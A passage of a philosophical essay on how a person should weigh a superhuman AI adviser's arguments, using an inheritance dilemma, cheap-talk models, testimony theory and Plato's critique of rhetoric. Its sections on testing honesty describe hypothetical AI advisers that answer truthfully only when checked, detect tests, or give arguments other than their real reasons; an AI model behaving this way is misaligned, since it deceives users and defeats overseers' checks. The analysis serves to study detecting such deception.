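Ruth can't appeal to Good's theorem as a reason to keep listening. The main assumption that fails is that she will update correctly, which here includes allowing for how the adviser chose its arguments. The theorem also assumes that the information is free, which is only roughly true because listening takes several evenings. Nilanjan Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that free evidence may not be worth having, even for someone who updates in the textbook way, if her inquiry is biased.

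### Five rules for the orchard

A listener who takes a superhuman arguer's case at face value can become far too confident in its conclusion. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, then hears an argument that seems to have a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If she accepts that ratio, her odds rise from 1:999 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. But in the earlier model, being persuaded by an arguer who searches 1,000 candidates has a likelihood ratio of only 1.35, so her odds should be 1.35:999, a probability of about 0.135%.

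If she had ignored the argument, she would have stayed at 0.1% and lost very little. If Ruth started with a 20% chance that it is permissible for her to sell, ignoring the adviser leaves her at 20%, while a likelihood ratio of 1.35 would put her at 25%. The 20% may be hard to remember once the adviser has convinced her, because her old opinion will seem like a mistake she has corrected, so she should write it down before they talk. She can still use anything she can check for herself. If the adviser mentions a letter in which her father released her from the promise, she can look for it.

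Ruth could instead cap how far the adviser can move her. The adviser can't persuade her of true claims more than 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of being persuaded is at most 1 divided by the chance that the adviser would persuade her of a false claim. If she thinks that chance is 5%, the cap is 20, however strong the argument feels. A claim that started at 1 in 1,000 could rise to at most about 2%, not 91%.

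Unlike ignoring arguments altogether, a cap lets weaker arguers change her mind. Even a little doubt about the adviser lowers the cap a lot. Suppose she is 90% sure that the adviser would never argue convincingly for a falsehood, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it could convince her of anything. The cap is then 10, meaning that the adviser can multiply her odds by at most 10. She should apply this limit to all its arguments on the question taken together, because ten arguments that each doubled her odds would multiply them by 1,024. On the orchard question, the adviser could almost certainly have convinced her of either side, so the cap is close to 1, which amounts to ignoring its arguments.

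A third possibility is to believe the conclusion but not act on it yet. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against certain strange philosophical conclusions, such as the simulation argument, and has never met anyone who fully lives by them. Ruth could likewise accept that she is free to sell the orchard and still keep it. Waiting has an advantage, because she can sell later but probably couldn't get the land back. But the district would have to wait for its clinic, and the buyer may go elsewhere. The adviser could also use the belief as a premise the next evening. If Ruth accepts that her father can no longer be owed anything, she may soon change her mind about his other wishes too.

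Waiting and rechecking without the adviser gets Ruth away from its speed and the volume of what it says, and the political experiments suggest that some of the effect would wear off. But in the opening case she was still convinced after a week away, and on her own she is likely to repeat her mistakes. Waiting helps more if it gives her time to get evidence from someone else. Alexander admires medicine because doctors distrust even plausible new findings until many studies have tested them and special institutions have sifted the results. Ruth has no studies to wait for, but she could describe the orchard and the promise to several sensible people who have never spoken to the adviser. She should leave out its argument, or she might pass on her own mistake.

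Finally, Ruth could hear the strongest opposing case first, so the adviser would have to argue that the dead can be wronged before arguing that she may sell. She could then compare the two arguments, though she may simply end up agreeing with the second. When Alexander read Velikovsky and his critics, he believed whichever he had read most recently. The exercise is useful mainly as a test of her judgment. If each argument convinces her in turn, her sense of conviction doesn't distinguish between them, and she should go back to the opinion she wrote down. If only one convinces her, that may be evidence, but she would need to know that the adviser had tried equally hard on both sides.

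In Ruth's case, the first two rules leave her belief about where it started. The other three give her time or show that she is easy to persuade, but they don't settle whether she may sell. Her best course is probably to write down her starting view, treat the adviser's success in persuading her as almost no evidence, and use any delay to consult people it hasn't influenced.

### What discounting costs

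A listener who discounts every surprising argument will also reject the sound ones. Suppose a Liverpool merchant in the 1780s has grown up thinking of the slave trade as a respectable business, and his own ships take part in it. He reads a pamphlet arguing that the trade is a terrible wrong, and he can't answer it. If he tells himself that clever people can make anything sound convincing, he will go on believing the trade is respectable and stay in it.

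He would be wrong to treat an ordinary pamphleteer as a superhuman arguer. Suppose he gives the pamphlet's conclusion a probability of 5%, and that being persuaded by a writer of this sort has a likelihood ratio of 7.1, the figure for 100 candidates in the earlier model. One pamphlet should raise his probability to 27%. A second and third, with different arguments and equally independent evidence, should raise it to 73% and then 95%. If each ratio were 1, he would stay at 5% however many pamphlets he read. The right discount therefore depends on the arguer, and a rule that suits Ruth's adviser would be far too strict for most people.

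Alexander acknowledges this drawback. He thinks people who never learn to distrust persuasive arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Once they have made the possibility well known, more cautious people can start to consider it. He also notes that what sounds too weird to believe depends on a person's upbringing; in some circles, the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work. People who ignore arguments keep the beliefs they already have, whether those are wise or monstrous.

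Resisting a persuasive moral argument can also be right. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay had been researching the history of eugenics and found that almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thought Butler might just have been lucky. Butler and the merchant may both have refused to follow an argument they couldn't answer, and the refusal alone doesn't show which of them was right.

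A superhuman arguer makes this drawback harder to avoid. In Alexander's picture, a few bold people take strange arguments seriously, and everyone else waits to see what comes of it. That works if the bold people are at least somewhat more likely to be persuaded of truths than of falsehoods. If they all consult an adviser that can convince them of anything, their enthusiasm is no better evidence than Ruth's own conviction. People who follow Ruth's rule might then miss a moral truth that the adviser had found, unless they had some other way to learn about it.

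### When the adviser argues against the rule

The adviser can also argue against Ruth's rule. Suppose she says that she no longer lets its arguments change her mind. It could reply that this is how people have always protected their prejudices, and tell her about the Liverpool merchant. It could say that the rule was meant for manipulators, or that this particular argument is so simple that the rule doesn't apply. If it can convince her of either side of the question about the orchard, it can presumably convince her of these things too. A second rule about when to give up the first wouldn't help, because the adviser could argue against that as well.

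The regress stops if the rule covers everything the adviser argues, including what it says about the rule. This is less circular than it sounds, because Ruth adopted the rule after learning that the adviser could have convinced her of the opposite, not on the adviser's advice. The inference from that fact to a likelihood ratio of 1 is short enough for her to check, like the price of 14 acres.

A related objection to Huemer is that most experts on reasoning recommend critical thinking, so a layperson who followed his advice to trust experts would have to reject his conclusion. Huemer answers that he is addressing the experts, who have to judge his argument on its merits before anyone can defer to them. Ruth doesn't need to address a special audience, because her rule is to distrust only one source, and the case for the rule didn't come from that source.

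Ruth may still find the rule hard to keep, because it will seem stupid to her after a good argument against it, and she can predict this now. If Christensen is right about the drug, she can still resolve to follow it, because following it will only feel irrational. Beddor's reply to Kripke wouldn't forbid this, since it concerns intending to do something that will actually be irrational. She could make the rule easier to keep by agreeing with her brother that she won't sell for a year without his consent, and that he won't talk to the adviser in the meantime.

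The adviser might also convince Ruth first and then argue for the rule, warning her that other people are persuasive too and that she should now stick to what she believes. The Zoroastrian convert made this mistake when he let his book's teaching stop him from having the book checked. Ruth should therefore go back to the opinion she wrote down before the first conversation, rather than the one she holds when she remembers the rule.

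Ruth's rule might be mistaken, and if no argument can change it, she needs another way to correct it that the adviser doesn't control. The rule depends on how well the adviser can argue for both sides, which other people can test, as researchers have tested chatbots. If they found that the adviser could convince hardly anyone of things known to be false, Ruth would have a good reason to raise her cap that didn't rely on the adviser's arguments.

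## When persuasion comes down to trust in the arguer's honesty

Ruth has decided to treat being persuaded by the adviser as almost no evidence that it is right. But she knows that it argued for selling the orchard when it could have argued for keeping it. If it chose that side because it believes she may sell, and its beliefs about such things are usually right, she has a good reason to agree. That reason rests on the adviser's testimony rather than the quality of its argument, so it would be just as strong if the adviser had answered in one word.

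But the adviser, like a barrister, may not believe the case it is making, so Ruth should ask it outright whether it thinks she may sell. An honest adviser would then say so if someone had told it to argue for the sale. A dishonest one might say yes whatever it believed, so the value of the answer depends on how far she can trust the adviser.

### The weight of the adviser's word

Let h be the chance that the adviser is honest on this question, meaning that it argues for what it believes, and let a be the chance that its belief is right. If it isn't honest, suppose that its side has nothing to do with the truth, so it ends up on the true side half the time. Then:

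likelihood ratio = (ha + (1 − h)/2) ÷ (h(1 − a) + (1 − h)/2)

When h is 0.9 and a is 0.99, the chance that the adviser argues for the claim is 0.941 if the claim is true and 0.059 if it is false, a ratio of about 16.

| Chance that the adviser is honest | Ratio if its beliefs are 80% accurate | Ratio if 99% accurate | Ratio if always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 16 | 19 |
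| 99% | 3.9 | 66 | 199 |

If Ruth is only 50% sure that the adviser is honest, even an infallible adviser can at most triple the odds she gives its conclusion. A more intelligent adviser may well have more accurate beliefs, but she gains little from that unless she also has more reason to trust it.

Ruth started out 20% sure that selling is permissible. If the adviser's beliefs are 99% accurate, the three levels of trust in the table would raise that to 42%, 80% and 94%. If selling is worth 10 to her when it is permissible and −20 when it isn't, as in the earlier example, she should sell only if she is more than two-thirds sure. To get there from 20%, she needs a ratio of more than 8, so she would have to be about 80% sure that the adviser is honest. If its beliefs were only 80% accurate, even complete trust would not be enough, because the ratio could never exceed 4.

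A dishonest adviser might also argue for the side it believes is false, rather than pick a side at random. Suppose the adviser is 99% accurate and has a 90% chance of being honest on this question, but a 10% chance of wanting Ruth to believe a falsehood and arguing against whatever it believes. The ratio then falls from 16 to about 8. If the adviser is as likely to prefer falsehood as truth, the ratio is 1, however much it knows. If it is more likely to prefer falsehood, its support for a claim is evidence against the claim. Ruth couldn't safely exploit this by believing the opposite, since an adviser that foresaw her doing so could mislead her by arguing for the truth.

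### Relying on someone else's reasons

People rely on testimony for most of what they know. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. So either nobody knows the result, or some people know it by relying on evidence that only others have.

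Hardwig concludes that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson couldn't understand the expert's reasons. He thinks rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about his illness and then makes his own diagnosis replaces a better judgment with a worse one. Laypeople can still raise objections, but the expert has to decide whether they are any good. A layperson may have to accept that his objection fails even though it still seems good to him.

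This is sound advice for a patient with an honest doctor, but it would leave Ruth defenceless against a dishonest adviser. Hardwig allows laypeople not to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments themselves. An equally capable AI might be able to test the adviser's arguments without relying on its honesty, but Ruth can't, so its honesty matters a great deal to her.

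The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons instead of joining them as one more piece of evidence. Her argument, which she summarises in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On her account, a person should defer in this way if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

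Ruth's decision can depend on whether the adviser's word replaces her own reasons or is weighed alongside them. Suppose she is 70% sure that the adviser is honest, and its honest beliefs are 99% accurate. Its word would then be right about 84% of the time. If it replaces her own reasons, she should be 84% confident that she may sell the orchard, and she should sell. If she combines it with her initial confidence of 20%, she should be only 57% confident and keep the orchard.

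Raz argues for replacement on the grounds that people who overrule a better judge end up with a worse record. Suppose Ruth is right 70% of the time and an authority 90%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the authority is right in 27 cases out of 34. Ruth would be right 90% of the time if she always deferred to the authority, but 80% if she overruled it in half of their disagreements. Arnon Keren objects that she could suspend judgment when they disagree, which at least avoids error. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that when it does, Ruth would still do best to follow it.

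Another critic, Trent Dougherty, sees no reason for someone to set aside reasons she already has. He seems right about an adviser whose honesty is in doubt. If the adviser is honest, it may already have considered everything Ruth knows, so adding her reasons to its verdict could count them twice. If it is dishonest, she has only her own reasons to rely on. She shouldn't discard them until she has worked out whether the adviser is honest.

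Under Zagzebski's second test, Ruth may defer if the resulting belief is more likely to survive her own conscientious reflection. This may work with a wise friend, but a superhuman arguer could make either belief about the orchard survive her reflection, so it would pass the test whether or not it was honest.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman thinks laypeople can have evidence about which experts to trust, and he lists five sources of it:

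- the arguments that rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past records

He was thinking of a layperson choosing between two human experts. Several of these sources are much less useful against a superhuman arguer.

Watching the adviser win arguments tells Ruth the least about its honesty, because it would win an argument about the orchard on either side. If she watches it defeat a moral philosopher, she may conclude that it is very capable, and perhaps that its private beliefs are accurate, but she has no reason to think that it is arguing for those beliefs.

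Agreement helps only if the people who agree are partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. If X has already endorsed a claim, learning that Y endorses it too multiplies the odds by:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is also 1. The agreement of someone who sides with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, adds no evidence either. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

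A second copy of Ruth's adviser would probably be a reflector of this kind, and a thousand copies would be no better. The people it has persuaded would also be reflectors if it can persuade them of falsehoods as easily as truths. Goldman says a second person's agreement can count if they listened to the first person's reasons, thought of objections the first had missed, and found answers to them. Ruth's friends can't do this reliably with a superhuman arguer.

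Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who share the methods and beliefs the examiners consider fundamental. An examiner who judges the adviser by talking to it can be persuaded like any other listener. A certificate would be stronger evidence if the examiners' tests didn't depend on whether they found the adviser convincing.

Evidence about an arguer's interests remains useful. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who examined published research on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias might not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to test more promising drugs, but a reader should still want to know who funded a study.

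The effect of a suspected conflict of interest depends on which side the adviser argues for. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser is secretly working for the buyer and would argue for the sale regardless, and a 90% chance that it is honest and 99% accurate. If it argues for selling, the likelihood ratio is about 9. If it argues for keeping the orchard, the ratio is 99, because an adviser working for the buyer would never argue for keeping it.

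Ruth could often find out who pays a human expert. An AI adviser may also have biases from its training, and its makers may not know about them. Ruth is then left with its track record, which Goldman thinks may be a layperson's best source of evidence.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

An adviser that wants almost the same outcome as Ruth may still have a reason to mislead her. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can convey through cheap talk, which is messages that the listener can't verify and that don't directly affect either side's payoff.

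Suppose the right share of the orchard for Ruth to sell is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The adviser knows this share. Ruth wants to sell exactly that much, while the adviser wants her to sell slightly more, by an amount b, called its bias. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the share Ruth sells and the share that party wants her to sell.

If b is 0.05 and Ruth believes whatever number she hears, an adviser that knows the right share is 0.40 will say 0.45. She will expect this and subtract 0.05, so it will add more. Exact numbers therefore can't work, but rough ones can, because an adviser that exaggerates by a whole category may push her further than it wants. In an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing what it does, each message covers a range of shares, and each range is 4b longer than the one below it. Since the ranges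 must fit between 0 and 1, N different messages are possible only if:

2b × N × (N − 1) < 1

A bias of 0.05 allows at most three messages, which amount to "a little" for shares below 0.13, "some" for shares from 0.13 to 0.47, and "most" for higher shares. Ruth responds by selling the midpoint of that range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the right share is 0.40, the adviser wants her to sell 0.45. It tells her "some" because 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than 0.73 is.

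The number of possible messages falls quickly as the bias grows. As *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) sets out, four messages require a bias below 1/24, three a bias below 1/12, and two a bias below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. But small biases do only limited harm. With a bias of 0.05, the three rough messages still remove about 81% of Ruth's uncertainty, measured by variance.

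Ruth is worse off if she can only sell or not sell, and the adviser always wants her to sell. It would then send whichever message made a sale most likely, so she could learn nothing from its messages. It might still be useful on a related question. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the example of a seller with two products who wants to sell one and doesn't care which, so she has no reason to lie about which is better for the buyer. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both better off. Similarly, an adviser that just wanted the orchard sold could still be trusted to say which of two buyers would treat the land better.

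The model covers only claims that Ruth can't verify, such as the adviser's opinion about what she owes her father. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. For example, if her father had left a letter releasing her from the promise, and she could recognise his handwriting, the adviser could keep quiet about the letter but couldn't invent one.

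The model also assumes that Ruth knows the adviser's bias and interprets its messages perfectly. Its limit therefore applies to what she could reasonably learn from a self-interested adviser, but not to what a superhuman arguer could get her to believe. An honest adviser isn't subject to the limit, because it would tell her the exact share even if it wanted her to sell a little more.

### Establishing honesty without the adviser's arguments

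This difference suggests a way to test for honesty. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the limit on messages as a benchmark for language models whose preferences differ from the listener's. A language model that conveys fewer distinct messages than the limit may just be in a less informative equilibrium, but one that conveys substantially more is revealing more than this kind of cheap talk allows. If an adviser with a bias of 0.05 reliably told listeners which of ten ranges the right share fell into, self-interest within the cheap-talk model couldn't explain it. The adviser might be honest, or it might be giving up a small advantage now to win trust for later.

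The same doubt applies to a record of correct answers. Suppose Ruth initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest, a 40% chance that it answers yes-or-no questions at random, and a 10% chance that it is strategic, answering honestly when someone can check and otherwise arguing for whatever suits it. After it gets 20 checkable questions right, she can practically rule out random answers. But an honest adviser and a strategic one were equally likely to get them right, so the odds between them stay at 5 to 1, and another thousand wouldn't change that.

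Ruth should now be about 83% sure that the adviser is honest. If an honest adviser is right 99% of the time, the adviser's word on the orchard would have a likelihood ratio of about 10 if a strategic adviser would pick its side there without regard to the truth, and about 5 if a strategic adviser would prefer falsehoods. To do better, she needs questions that the adviser doesn't expect anyone to check. For example, someone could privately find out how an old property dispute ended, then ask about it along with other questions that nobody can answer. But a superhuman arguer might be good at spotting such tests, and if Ruth thinks it can spot them, she learns less when it passes.

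She could also compare what it tells different people. Her brother might say he wants to keep the orchard, and a friend might say she is eager to sell a similar one, in conversations the adviser can't connect. If it tells each of them what they want to hear, its opinion gives her no evidence. If ten people with different leanings all get the same answer, it is probably not flattering them or answering at random, since ten coin tosses all match only once in 512 tries on average. But an adviser that always favours selling land would be just as consistent. The testers could also change who benefits, for example by describing a buyer who wants to preserve the trees and a seller who wants to clear them. If the verdict favours the buyer whether or not the promise would be kept, the adviser is biased.

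Neither method shows what the adviser believes. Engineers with access to its internal workings might find out more. The trouble with the clever arguer in the earlier example was that he wrote his conclusion before looking at the signs. If engineers could tell that the adviser had settled on selling before it considered the promise, or that its private estimate disagreed with what it told Ruth, she would have a strong reason to distrust it. The engineers would first have to test their method on cases where they already knew whether the system was lying, and they couldn't rely on the adviser's explanation of what they found.

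Ruth can't do any of this herself, so she would be trusting the engineers. Hardwig describes such chains, in which one person has good reasons to believe that a second has good reasons to trust a third. She would still depend on others, but the chain helps if the people in it are easier for her to judge than the adviser is. Several engineers from rival organisations who have never discussed the orchard with the adviser would be better than one whom it has had months to win over.

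### From checkable questions to moral ones

Even excellent results on checkable questions wouldn't show that the adviser is right about promises to the dead. Ruth needs it to be honest on the moral question and to have accurate moral beliefs. Its honesty may well carry over to moral questions, especially if inspection shows that the adviser produces its moral and factual answers in the same way. Its accuracy is less likely to carry over, because an adviser can know a lot about eclipses and property law without knowing what Ruth owes her father.

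If the adviser is certainly honest but its moral beliefs are only 60% accurate, its word has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise Ruth's confidence in its conclusion from 20% to about 27%. If its moral beliefs are no more accurate than chance, even an honest report of them teaches her nothing about the promise.

Ruth could test the adviser's moral beliefs on questions she is already sure about. Goldman describes scientists judging one another this way, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. An adviser that thought it was acceptable for Ruth to poison her neighbour's well would fail. She would learn less from a pass, since any system that had learned from human writing could give the accepted answers to easy questions. Hard questions would distinguish better between advisers, but Ruth doesn't know the answers to those.

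Calibration can also favour the wrong adviser, since the Liverpool merchant would have rated highly one that approved of the slave trade. John Cottingham raised a similar worry about Zagzebski's theory. Moral outlooks depend on historical accidents, so people's reflections may be a poor guide to which moral authorities they should trust. Zagzebski accepts the danger but replies that people in very different ages have recognised the wisdom of figures such as Socrates and the Buddha. Their agreement offers some reassurance about these figures because they had different prejudices. A new AI adviser has no such history, and if it can persuade people of any culture, their agreement that it is wise would be weak evidence that it is.

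The factual parts of a moral question are easier, because the adviser's record is a better guide to them and some of its answers can be checked. Ruth may wonder whether the district really needs a clinic on that site, or whether her father wanted the orchard kept for her sake or for the trees'. If her doubt about selling comes mostly from questions like these, trusting the adviser's factual accuracy could resolve most of it, but wouldn't help her decide whether a promise can still bind her after the person who received it has died.

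### Deference and moral understanding

Some philosophers object to moral deference even when the adviser is reliable. Sarah McGrath points out that deferring on a purely moral question seems odd in a way that deferring on a factual one doesn't. Few people would think less of Ruth for asking a surveyor where her boundary runs. But if she sold the orchard and her only justification was that an expert had told her promises lapse at death, they might feel something was missing.

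Alison Hills thinks Ruth would lack moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong and being able to apply those reasons to other cases. Ruth might know from testimony that she may sell, but she would have to ask again to know what to do about her father's other wishes. She would also do the right thing without appreciating the reasons that made it right.

Zagzebski agrees that testimony can't provide moral understanding, although other people can help someone to reach it. She argues that moral beliefs can still rest on authority, as other beliefs can. This seems right, because a belief can be well founded before the person who holds it understands why it is true. Ruth also has to decide before the buyer leaves. If she knew that the money was clouding her judgment, she would be irresponsible to insist on her own conclusion just because she had reached it through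 her own understanding.

Deferring to a moral adviser may seem odd partly because moral experts are hard to identify, as McGrath herself has stressed. If people could establish that an adviser was honest and accurate, deferring to it might seem less strange. Hills's concern would remain, since even a perfectly reliable adviser's bare verdict wouldn't give Ruth the reasons for it. But that concern is a reason to keep trying to understand the verdict after accepting it, not a reason to think it false.

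A superhuman arguer makes it hard for people to tell whether they understand an issue. After several evenings, Ruth can explain why a debt needs someone to owe it to, apply the idea to wills, and answer objections. She could have done the same for the opposite view if the adviser had taught her that instead. In at least one of the two cases, she would be fluent in reasons that don't settle the question, and this would feel the same to her as understanding it.

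### What an argument adds to trust

If Ruth has good grounds to trust the adviser, its argument adds little to her confidence in the conclusion. An honest adviser that can argue for anything would have a convincing argument for its belief whether that belief was right or wrong, so the argument doesn't help her tell which. The adviser's stated confidence would be more useful. "I am 60% sure" and "I am 99% sure" should move her by very different amounts, even if the same argument follows.

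Ruth can still learn from the argument what its conclusion depends on. Suppose the adviser's reasoning assumes that nobody alive is relying on the promise, but Ruth remembers that her aunt gave up a claim to the orchard because of it. The adviser didn't know this, and an honest adviser may change its mind once she mentions it. If it had said only "you may sell", she might never have realised that her aunt's decision was relevant.

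Hearing the argument also lets her trust different parts of it to different degrees. She can accept what the adviser says about the law because of its record, do the sums herself, and be more careful with the claim that debts end when nobody is left to be let down. An honest adviser could tell her which step it was least sure of and give her the best case against it. It could also help her gain the understanding Hills values, because she would have reason to think the considerations it offered were the ones that mattered.

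For that, the adviser must be honest about its reasons as well as its conclusion. It might sincerely believe that Ruth may sell because the clinic will save lives, but talk about debts and the dead because it predicts that this will persuade her more effectively. Its conclusion would still be good testimony, but she would learn nothing from its argument about why the conclusion was true, and she might apply a bad principle to the next promise she made. So she should ask whether the argument she heard is the one that convinced the adviser.

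## The ancient dispute between rhetoric and dialectic

If Ruth can't establish that her adviser is honest, she could look for a way of arguing that exposes a bad case whoever is making it. Plato thought dialectic, the art of testing a claim by question and answer, was such a method, and he contrasted it with rhetoric, the art of persuading an audience. The dispute developed in Athens in the fifth century BC, when citizens settled lawsuits and public policy by listening to speeches and voting. Teachers known as sophists charged for lessons in speaking and argument, and critics complained that they taught people to win whether or not they were right.

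### Speech as a drug

Gorgias, a celebrated speaker from Sicily, gave a bold account of the power of speech in his *Encomium of Helen*, which Rosamond Kent Sprague included in a 1972 collection of the sophists' writings. The work defends Helen of Troy, whom the Greeks blamed for leaving her husband and causing a war. Gorgias argues that she left because of the gods, force, persuasion, or love, and that she is blameless in every case. He compares the effect of speech on the soul to that of drugs on the body. Just as some drugs cure and others kill, some speeches give people courage and others bewitch them.

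Gorgias thinks speech has this power because people know so little. If everyone remembered the past, understood the present and foresaw the future, speeches wouldn't affect them as they do, but people rely on opinion, which he calls slippery. He gives the example of a speech that sways a crowd because it is skilfully written, not because it is true. Łapiński (2025), in *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, connects this low estimate of human knowledge with Gorgias's idea of rhetoric as an art that aims at persuasion. The results from the students who argued with GPT-4.5 fit the idea quite well, since truth had an advantage only among those who were already confident.

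Gorgias compared speech to a drug to excuse Helen, but the comparison also bears on whether persuasion is evidence. If a speech works like a drug, being persuaded of a claim is no more reason to believe it than feeling cheerful after wine is a reason to think that life is going well. Unlike a drug, however, which works whether or not the patient understands it, an argument works partly through premises that the listener could reject. A reader of the *Encomium* may resist its argument by noticing that its list of causes omits the possibility that Helen knew she was doing wrong and freely chose to go. Gorgias ends by calling the speech a diversion for himself, so perhaps he didn't believe the argument either.

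Protagoras, the most famous of the sophists, reportedly taught that every subject has two opposed arguments. He also had a reputation for making the weaker argument the stronger, and Aristotle thought people were right to object to that. The charge is ambiguous, because a "weaker" argument may be one for a falsehood or just one that is currently losing. Helping the Liverpool pamphleteer write a better attack on the slave trade would also have made a weaker argument stronger. Athenians made the same accusation against Socrates, whom Plato presents as the sophists' great opponent.

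In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates attributes an example of the bad kind to Tisias, an early teacher of rhetoric. A weak but brave man attacks a strong coward and steals his cloak. Since the truth sounds unlikely, neither man tells it in court. The coward claims that his attacker had help. The brave man shows that they were alone and asks how someone his size could have attacked someone so big. The jurors weren't there, so they have to judge mostly by what usually happens.

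The anonymous *Dissoi Logoi* (*Contrasting Arguments* in T. M. Robinson's 1979 translation) is an example of arguing both sides. Most scholars date it to about 400 BC and see a possible influence of Protagoras, according to the Cambridge translation (2012), though some put it half a century later. In one chapter, the author first argues that justice and injustice are the same. It is just to lie to a sick parent who refuses medicine by hiding it in the food, to steal a sword from a relative who is about to kill himself, and for a prisoner who has sworn to betray his city to break his oath. The author then argues the opposite. If the same thing is both just and unjust, then anyone who has treated his parents justly has also treated them unjustly, which is absurd.

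Readers can't tell which side the author believes. In the chapter on good and bad, he sides with those who think the two are the same, and a little later he says he thinks they are different. But reading both speeches about justice is more useful than reading only one. The first shows that the same kind of act, such as lying, can be just on one occasion and unjust on another. The second shows that being just is different from being unjust. These conclusions are compatible, and they seem to conflict only because "the same thing" changes its meaning. Someone who heard only the first speech might conclude that nothing is really unjust.

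The chapter on truth contains a similar shift. Several people sitting in a row each say "I am an initiate", but only one of them is, so the same words are both true and false. In *Excavating Dissoi Logoi 4*, Bailey asks why this chapter might have interested later sceptics. Perhaps it was how easily an unwary listener could conclude that no statement is truer than its opposite.

Ruth could look for an ambiguous word in her adviser's two arguments. "Nobody is owed anything" might mean that nobody alive can demand that she keep her promise, or that breaking it would wrong nobody. The first meaning is easy to accept, but the argument for selling depends on the second.

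### The orator and the doctor

In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), the character Gorgias boasts that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who were refusing medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them when the doctor couldn't. He also says that if a trained speaker and a doctor competed before an assembly to be appointed physician, the speaker would get the job.

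At the bedside, Gorgias argues for the treatment a doctor has already chosen, so a patient he persuades is probably right to agree. In the assembly, however, the speaker argues for himself, and the citizens have only his performance to judge by.

Socrates concentrates on the second boast. The speaker wouldn't be more convincing than a doctor to an audience of doctors, so he must be more convincing to people who know nothing about medicine. An ignorant speaker therefore persuades ignorant listeners better than an expert could. He doesn't need to know anything about health, only how to seem more knowledgeable than the experts. Gorgias replies only that it is very convenient to be a match for the professionals after learning a single art. He has already compared rhetoric to boxing, and said that nobody should blame the trainer if a pupil goes home and hits his father. This is a fair defence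 of teachers, but it doesn't help a listener work out what sort of speaker she is facing.

Socrates then tells Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, that rhetoric is a kind of flattery, and that it is to justice as cookery is to medicine. Cooks pretend to know which foods are best, as a doctor would, but they aim at pleasure. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children, he says, the doctor would starve.

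This is a good account of what happens when a speaker aims for the audience's approval. It fits Ruth's adviser less well, because a flatterer tells people what they already want to hear, and the adviser overturned a belief she had held for ten years. Socrates also does not condemn all rhetoric. Later in the dialogue, he distinguishes a genuine art of rhetoric from the flattering kind.

In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates argues that a genuine art of rhetoric would require knowledge. He imagines a speaker who doesn't know what a horse is and persuades an equally ignorant friend to take a donkey into battle. That would be ridiculous, but a speaker who advises a whole city without knowing good from evil could do terrible harm.

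Socrates' main argument for this is about how to deceive people. People are easiest to fool about things that differ only slightly, so a speaker who moves by small steps can lead them to the opposite of what they first believed without their noticing. Moore (2014) gives the example that at noon, it is easier to convince someone that it is one o'clock than that it is midnight. Socrates infers that a skilled deceiver has to know exactly how things resemble and differ from one another, and so has to know the truth about them. He adds that rhetoric is most powerful with disputed words like "just" and "good", and least powerful with words like "iron", which everyone understands the same way.

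Even if this argument works, it shows only that the best deceivers are knowledgeable, and a knowledgeable speaker may still be dishonest. It may not show even that. A forger needs to know what shopkeepers look for on a banknote, which is far less than the mint knows about making one. Similarly, the adviser has to know which moral claims look alike to Ruth, but not which of them are true. The adviser also meets some of Socrates' other requirements. It can learn which speeches persuade which kinds of people, and it can answer questions, which he complains that books can't do.

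### Question and answer as a check

In dialectic, one person asks short questions and the other answers them. The answerer should say what he believes, and the questioner may build only on those answers. Early in Plato's *Republic*, for example, Socrates considers the view that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. He asks whether a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend should return them if the friend goes mad and wants them back. Everyone agrees that he shouldn't, so the definition needs to change. The people defending it don't have to trust Socrates, because they themselves accepted both the definition and the judgment that counts against it.

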